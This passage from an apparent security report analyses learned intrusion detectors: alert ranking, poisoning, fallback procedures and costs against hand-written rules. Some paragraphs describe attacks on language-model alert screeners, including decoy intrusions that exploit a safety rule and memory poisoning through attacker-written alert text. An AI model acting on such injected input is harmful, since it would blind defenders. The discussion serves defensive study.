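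The best version, which averaged 0.92, scores an alert partly by what happens after it, which delays the result by half the comparison window, for example 30 minutes. When Uetz and colleagues used only earlier alerts, so that each alert could be ranked immediately, the average fell to 0.75. They call the loss manageable, but it removes nearly all of the advantage over ranking by severity.

Applied to the illustrative network at a false positive rate of 0.1%, these averages give a rough idea of what five analysts would find in the 180 alarms they can read. The calculation assumes that the scores of true and false alarms follow bell curves of equal width:

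| Reading order | AUROC | True alarms read, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.50 | 1.6 |
| By severity | 0.72 | about 4 |
| Risk-based, immediate | 0.75 | between 4 and 5 |
| Risk-based, after a delay | 0.92 | between 7 and 8 |

Most of the data came from test networks with simulated users, and only one of the eight datasets recorded real legitimate activity. In two of the datasets, more than 80% of the alerts were true, a far higher share than in an operations centre where one alert in 10,000 is true. Uetz and colleagues also did not study how analysts would use the ranking, and analysts might not trust it enough to leave the lower-ranked alerts unread.

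None of the eight datasets contained a poisoned detector. The method might work fairly well with one, because a learned detector that misjudges ordinary activity would raise many alarms of the same type, which a score based on variety would rank low. A flood of decoy alarms is harder to handle. Risk-based alerting seems more vulnerable to decoys than Uetz and colleagues allow when they argue that decoys work equally well without it. If people read alarms at random, decoys take up attention in proportion to their number, but an attacker who knows the scoring can push an innocent machine to the top of the list by setting off a few different alarms about it.

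### Screening that learns from analysts

Other tools learn from analysts' past decisions which alerts to close or pass on. One system reduced false positives by 53% in an enterprise, according to the survey by Ndichu and colleagues. Another, DeepCASE, cut the workload by 90% by grouping alerts that follow similar events, so that an analyst can judge a whole group at once.

Ndichu and colleagues also acknowledge that little of the survey's evidence comes from practice. Of 87 core studies, only nine used real operations data or a working deployment. Six of those nine were peer-reviewed trials of a tool, and four of the six share authors with the survey, as they disclose. Tests against an attacker who adapts to the tool are rare. Ndichu and colleagues warn that feeding analysts' decisions back into the detector could cause "suppression drift or attacker-controlled blind spots", in which the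 system gradually learns to silence alerts that matter.

An attacker could create such a blind spot without corrupting any labels. Patton and colleagues described how an attacker can repeat a harmless action until an administrator filters out its alarm. The same trick could work on a tool that learns from analysts' correct dismissals.

The opposite attack would make the screening tool useless. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes a system whose explicit safety rule makes this attack easy to analyse. A language model screens alerts by following written instructions, which the system revises using analysts' recent decisions to dismiss or escalate. The system accepts a revision only if the model still escalates every alert that analysts escalated in a sample of 100. If no revision passes, all alerts go back to people.

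On one of the four kinds of alert tested, the instructions kept all eight threats in the sample while letting the model close about 83 of the 92 harmless alerts. On later alerts, the system still caught every threat for three of the four kinds, but only 80.7% for the fourth. Eight threats were too few to rule out such a drop, since catching all eight is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 31%.

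An attacker can exploit the safety rule by making a genuine but expendable intrusion attempt that looks almost exactly like a common harmless event. If an analyst correctly escalates the alert and it enters the sample of 100, every acceptable set of instructions has to escalate it, and probably most of the harmless alerts that resemble it. If no instructions can escalate that alert, the system withdraws itself and returns the whole queue to the staff. Chen and colleagues write that this fallback leads to less automation but never to an undetected intrusion, which is true only if the staff can read the whole queue.

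A language model that screens alerts can also be poisoned if it keeps notes between cases. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes attacks in which an agent saves corrupted input to its memory during normal work. Alerts can contain text that the attacker wrote, such as a file name or a web request, so a screening agent would handle such input all day. According to the paper, one earlier attack of this kind is unrealistic because the agent had to store the same text hundreds of times, and a simple check for duplicates would stop it.

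Chen and colleagues have analysts recheck a sample of the alerts that their system closed. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it, and has a second agent challenge each proposed decision. They report that it substantially improved screening in a test on 1,247 alerts from a four-day attack scenario. The design makes mistaken dismissals less likely, but it cannot help if the evidence itself is harmless until the day of the intrusion. A screening tool that learns therefore needs the same source limits, release tests and stored versions as the detector behind it.

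### When alarms surge

A sudden rise in alarms can mean that the detector has changed or that the traffic has. Operators can tell which by running the protected legitimate events through the current detector and an older one. If poisoning has raised the false positive rate from 0.01% to 1%, the current version will flag about 1,000 of 100,000 events and the older one about ten. If both flag about ten, the detector is sound and the cause is a flood, newly installed software or a real attack, so restoring an older version would not help.

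If the detector has changed, operators can withdraw it by degrees:

| Step | What supports it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop retraining, and save the current detector and its data | Reasoning: a frozen detector learns nothing more from the attacker | The detector falls behind legitimate changes |
| 2. Restore the newest version that passes the protected test | Kloft and Laskov's mathematical analysis of a detector that does this automatically | The detector loses what it learned since |
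| 3. Change from blocking to alerting | Microsoft's advice in 2023, and the cost calculation for blocking | Intrusions continue until someone responds |
| 4. Mute only the affected class of alarms | Judgement | A blind spot the attacker may have wanted |
| 5. Keep a simpler protection running throughout | Mostly judgement, with some simulated evidence | Upkeep of a second system |
| 6. Give each exception an owner and an end date | Measurements of how long exclusions last, but no test of the remedy | The noise may return |

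The order of the steps is a judgement based on how much detection each one gives up. The first two may take only minutes and can end the problem. Even if a month-old version's false positive rate has drifted to 0.03%, it raises 300 false alarms a day on the illustrative network, compared with 10,000 from the poisoned version. If blocking is cutting off legitimate users, operators should take the third step at once and investigate afterwards.

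Turning off blocking gives the attacker part of what they may have wanted. Operators can reduce that gain by leaving blocking on for exact matches with known attacks, since this matching does not depend on the poisoned detector. The fallback can also help them decide what to read during a flood. *Two Can Play That Game* (2018) simulated an attacker who tries to overload a team that inspects alerts, and concluded that a simple written rule for allocating staff remains a serious candidate for use. The rule let the backlog grow larger than a learned policy did, but it recovered from the first barrage, and people could understand it.

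Operators should make each exception as narrow as they can. If the detector wrongly flags a legitimate program, they can exempt that exact file by its cryptographic fingerprint rather than by its name, which an intruder could copy. They will need to renew the exception at each software update, which also gives them a reason to review it.

The end date has to take effect automatically. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U found that maintainers withdrew almost no exclusions after two years, so a reminder to review the exception later is unlikely to work. For example, the alarms could return after 30 days without blocking, and the owner would have to give a reason before muting them again.

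Meanwhile the detector should keep recording the muted alarms so that analysts can check a few. If they read ten a day for 30 days and 1% of the muted alarms are true, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one true alarm. If only one in 400 is true, the rate at which an alarm is just worth reading, the chance is 53%. Finding no true alarms in a month is therefore fairly good evidence that the muted alarms include no frequent intrusion, but weak evidence that they include no rare one.

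## What the learned component costs in security

An organisation would need few of the source limits, release tests and stored versions described above if its detector didn't learn. In their closing section, Barreno and colleagues asked, "Does adding machine learning to a system introduce vulnerability?" It does, because attackers can change a learned detector through its training data, which they can't do to fixed rules. But fixed rules have weaknesses too, so the two kinds of detector should be compared after attackers have responded to both.

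### How attackers respond to each kind

An attacker who faces fixed rules can often read them and alter an intrusion until no rule matches. Nothing the attacker sends will change the rules, unless a program generates them from traffic. Keeping up with new software flaws is a harder problem for the rule writers. Ariffin and colleagues note that the CVE programme, a public catalogue of these flaws, added 48,185 entries in 2025. That is about 130 a day, and any of them might allow an intrusion that no existing rule describes.

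A learned detector can catch an intrusion that nobody has described, if the intrusion resembles earlier ones or looks unusual enough. Attackers can respond by probing the detector. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) measured how many innocent-looking words a spammer has to add to get half of the blocked spam through. Against a logistic regression filter, a spammer needed 20 words after sending about 4,300 test messages, and nine after sending about 69,000.

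Attackers can probe fixed rules in the same way, so evasion is a problem for both kinds of detector, but learning also exposes a detector to poisoning.

### Adaptation and exposure

Barreno and colleagues describe a tension in any defence against poisoning. A detector that relies more on its designers' prior knowledge adapts less to the data, and one that relies more on the data is easier to attack. They express this through regularisation, a standard technique in which the learning algorithm chooses the rule *f* that minimises:

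(total error of *f* on the training data) + *λJ*(*f*)

*J*(*f*) penalizes rules that are complicated or that depart from what the designers expected, and *λ* sets the weight of that penalty. If *λ* is zero, the algorithm fits only the data, but if *λ* is very large, the data hardly matters and the detector behaves like a fixed rule.

The spherical detector from the earlier example shows the effect. Suppose its designers expect the centre to lie at *m*₀, and the penalty is the squared distance from that point. With *N* training events *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, where *n* = *N*, the best centre is:

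*m* = (*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ + *λm*₀) / (*N* + *λ*)

The penalty works like *λ* extra training events at the expected centre that no attacker can alter. The table compares two changes to a detector trained on 10,000 legitimate events. In the first, an attacker adds 1,000 events at the edge of the sphere before a single retraining. In the second, all the legitimate traffic moves by one radius without an attack, perhaps because the organisation has installed new software.

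| *λ* | Shift caused by the attacker, in radii | Shift after the legitimate change, in radii |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.091 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.048 | 0.50 |
| 90,000 | 0.010 | 0.10 |

The strongest penalty cuts the attacker's effect to about a ninth, but it also makes the detector follow only a tenth of a real change in traffic. If the traffic shifts by one radius, the detector's centre is still 0.9 radii away from the new traffic's centre. If legitimate traffic fills a flat disc evenly, 55% of it then falls outside the detector's sphere, compared with about 6% after the attack on the unpenalised detector. A detector constrained tightly enough to resist poisoning can therefore raise more false alarms after an ordinary software change than the poisoning would have caused.

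In every row, the attacker's shift is about a tenth of the legitimate one. This kind of penalty discounts all data equally, so it cannot increase the attacker's disadvantage relative to honest users. A constraint works better if it mainly limits evidence that attackers can easily supply, as a cap on each source does. Stern and colleagues proposed something similar for spam filters, according to Virus Bulletin. The filter would move the score of any word that an outsider could guess towards a neutral 0.5, and keep relying on words peculiar to one person's mail. It would also lose some honest evidence, but only the kind an attacker could have forged.

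Lowd and Meek retrained their logistic regression filter with a stronger penalty, equivalent to multiplying *λ* by ten, and the spammer then needed 60% to 100% more words to evade it. The filter was still easier to evade than a simpler one based on word counts, and they expected an even stronger penalty to make it less accurate when nobody was attacking.

Some continually trained detectors avoid forgetting by using a penalty of this kind, which discourages changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier traffic. Ariffin and colleagues tested one such method with benign traffic present at every training stage. It finished at 77% accuracy, no better than without the penalty and about what a detector would score by passing all traffic. In their experiments, replaying stored examples adapted best, raising accuracy to 99.9%, but it also depended most on old data staying clean, and their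 label attack corrupted the stored examples.

### What retraining repairs

There is also evidence that adapting makes a filter safer. Lowd and Meek added innocent-looking words to spam until it passed their two filters. Under these attacks, the word-count filter blocked 63% to 87% less spam, and the other filter blocked over 99% less. They then retrained both filters on mail that included the altered spam, correctly labelled. The same attacks now changed the amount of blocked spam by less than 1.5%, and in three of the four tests the filter blocked slightly more than it had originally.

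The altered spam was meant to get past the filter, not to do harm as training data. Once it was labelled as spam, the filter learned from it to treat the words the spammer had been using as signs of spam. Virus Bulletin described this as retraining that worked "even when the retraining data had been poisoned", which is accurate only in a narrow sense.

The dictionary attack on SpamBayes also trains the filter on correctly labeled spam full of innocent words, and it causes false positives. Lowd and Meek reported only how much spam the retrained filters blocked, so their result doesn't show whether the filters also blocked more legitimate mail. They duplicated the new messages to give them extra weight, which helped the filters adapt. The same duplication would give a poisoner's messages more weight relative to the older mail that protects the filter.

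Lowd and Meek called these experiments preliminary and assumed that operators can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. Even so, a frozen filter could have gone on missing nearly all of the altered spam, so freezing a detector permanently is a poor general answer to poisoning. Freezing makes more sense as a temporary step while operators look for poisoned data, or when attackers have little chance to probe the detector.

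### Does learned detection work on a real network?

The comparison so far assumes that a learned detector catches more intrusions than fixed rules when nobody is attacking the detector itself. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) questioned this for network anomaly detection. They observed that few organisations used such detectors despite extensive published research. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to what it has seen than at finding something new, which is what people most want from an anomaly detector.

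They added several practical difficulties. Errors are unusually harmful in intrusion detection, and good training data is scarce. Normal traffic is hard to model because it varies so much between networks and over time. When an alarm reports only that an event is unusual, the operator has to work out what it means, a problem they called the semantic gap. These difficulties also make sound evaluation hard. They did not conclude that machine learning was useless for security, since learned filters had already succeeded against spam, where examples of both spam and legitimate mail are plentiful.

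A test from September 2026 suggests that the difficulty of moving between networks remains. Tang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest*, trained a learned detector on a public benchmark of 2.5 million records. They took care that no identical record appeared in both the training and the test data. The detector caught 97% of the benchmark's attacks at a false positive rate of 0.44%. They then ran it on traffic recorded in their own laboratory, beside Suricata, a free detector that uses hand-written rules:

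| | Attacks caught, of 105 | False positives, of 433 normal events |
|---|---|---|
| Suricata's rules | 61 | 97 |
| Learned detector | 1 | 0 |
| Alarm only if both agree | 1 | 0 |

Judging by the last row, Suricata had also caught the learned detector's one attack, so adding the learned detector found nothing new. In five further sessions of a minute each, the rules caught 87% of attacks on average and the learned detector raised no alarms. On ordinary traffic from a few laptops and phones, it flagged 439 of 2,375 connections. Tang and colleagues do not call these false positives, because nobody had labelled the traffic, but most of them probably were.

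Part of the cause may be that the detector had learned details of the benchmark's own network. Three features accounted for a third of its total feature importance. All three were derived from a packet's "time to live", a counter that falls by one at each router and so partly reflects how far away a machine is. However, removing these features hardly changed the benchmark score, so they cannot be the whole explanation.

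This test was small, and its live attacks were port scans, password guessing and similar activity that rule writers know well, so it is weak evidence about new intrusions. Nobody tried to poison the detector. But the test gives a reason not to assume that a learned detector will perform as well in live use as it does on a benchmark. Even the benchmark performance would be inadequate on the illustrative network, where a false positive rate of 0.44% means 4,400 false alarms a day, above the break-even of 3,590.

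*ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It compares its own learned detector with Suricata on a replayed recording of a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and attributes Suricata's result to its need for an existing rule before it can raise an alarm. The paper presents this as support for Sommer and Paxson, whom it credits with the view that learned detection needs no prior knowledge of a threat, but their argument was closer to the reverse. The botnet dates from 2011, and the paper notes that rules for it may once have existed and later been retired. A missing rule for a 15-year-old botnet shows that rule sets have gaps, but it doesn't show how either kind of detector would handle a new intrusion.

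Neither paper answers Sommer and Paxson's main objection. The data problem also persists, since Ariffin and colleagues were still using attacks from 2017. Tang and colleagues propose to train their detector on local traffic, the obvious remedy for poor transfer between networks. This also exposes the detector to poisoning, because outsiders can send traffic to the local network. Tang and colleagues would therefore use only labelled and checked data, and never retrain automatically on live traffic.

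### What the detector is worth when it is sometimes off

Suppose a learned detector does transfer well and catches nine of the illustrative network's ten daily intrusions, while fixed rules catch six. Each catch saves $20,000, as before, and the cost of handling alarms is left out. The detector is off for a share *u* of the time, because of poisoning or anything else. With no fallback, it saves this much a day on average:

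$180,000 × (1 − *u*)

If fixed rules take over whenever it is off, the average becomes:

$180,000 × (1 − *u*) + $120,000 × *u*

| Share of time off | Learned detector, no fallback | Learned detector, rules take over | Fixed rules alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $180,000 | $180,000 | $120,000 |
| 10% | $162,000 | $174,000 | $120,000 |
| 33% | about $120,000 | about $160,000 | $120,000 |
| 50% | $90,000 | $150,000 | $120,000 |
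| 100% | $0 | $120,000 | $120,000 |

Without a fallback, the learned detector is worth more than fixed rules only if it is switched off less than a third of the time. With a fallback, it is never worth less than fixed rules, even if attackers keep it off permanently.

The one-third limit is too high if intruders strike more often during outages. If intrusions tripled to 30 a day whenever no detector was running, as in the earlier deterrence example, the learned detector would have to be off less than about 10% of the time. Falling back on the rules removes most of this problem if they deter intruders about as well as the learned detector does.

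Even if the organisation can fall back on rules, an attacker can still gain from getting the learned detector switched off. An attacker planning a single intrusion would have a 40% chance of getting past the rules, compared with 10% against the learned detector. The fallback guarantees only that the organisation is no worse off than if it had never bought the learned detector.

Even this guarantee depends on operators noticing that something is wrong. If poisoning reduced the learned detector to four catches a day without anyone noticing, it would save $80,000, and the rules would never take over because nobody would have switched the detector off. Running the rules alongside the learned detector at all times avoids this problem but produces more alarms. The rules also have to stay current. If the staff neglected them until they caught only four intrusions a day, the learned detector would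 again be worth less than well-kept rules once it was off more than 60% of the time.

### Upkeep

With a fallback, the learned detector saves at most $60,000 a day more than the rules alone, so its upkeep has to cost less than that. At the earlier figure of $50 an alarm, an analyst who clears 36 alarms a day costs $1,800 a day. At the same rate, four extra people to maintain the detector, check its data and run the release tests would cost $7,200 a day.

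Clean data may cost more than the staff. A release test needs 100,000 legitimate events to have an 84% chance of catching a doubling of false alarms. Having analysts check each event at $50 would cost $5 million, or about $13,700 a day if they renewed the set yearly. Total upkeep would then be about $20,900 a day, and the learned detector would pay for itself only if it was on at least 35% of the time.

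Operators can label data with less work. Tang and colleagues plan to record traffic on controlled parts of the network and label it by the times at which they staged attacks. This method assumes that nobody else was attacking at the time. A detector that replays stored examples requires further work. Ariffin and colleagues recommend protecting the stored examples against changes and periodically rechecking their labels.

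These costs do not shrink in proportion to the organisation's size. A site with one intrusion a day instead of ten would gain at most $6,000 from the learned detector, and at this level of upkeep would lose money even if nobody attacked the detector. Such a site might do better with a supplier that spreads the upkeep over many customers, though a poisoned update would then reach all of them.

### Costs that fixed rules share

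Much of the trouble described so far would exist without a learned component. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Mulders et al., 2025) studied the hand-written rules that a commercial operations centre used on two customers' networks. Over 390 days, the rules raised about 30 million alerts, or roughly 77,000 a day, and the centre reported 42 incidents, or about one every nine days.

The ratio makes the rules look worse than they were. The centre counted an incident only when at least one step of an attack had succeeded, so alerts about failed attacks count as noise. The ratio also includes alerts from rules that the centre had suppressed, which its analysts would not have had to read. But the suppressed rules are evidence that operators mute fixed rules, in this case because the false alarms outweighed the detection the rules offered.

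Teuwen and colleagues also found a trade-off that resembles the one in learned detectors. Rule writers expect rules that match a general feature of malicious behaviour to catch more variants, but these rules caused significantly more work for analysts than specific ones. The rules that contributed most to finding incidents matched single known indicators, such as an address already linked to an attack. Rules also need upkeep, and this centre updated its set every day from public, commercial and in-house sources.

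A fair comparison therefore counts against learning only the drawbacks it adds to those of fixed rules. If operators kept the fixed rules muted a tenth of the time, the rules would catch an average of 5.4 intrusions a day instead of six. A learned detector with no fallback would then catch more than the rules as long as it was off less than 40% of the time, up from the earlier limit of a third. The drawbacks that remain specific to learning are that it needs clean data and that outsiders can make it misjudge other people's traffic.
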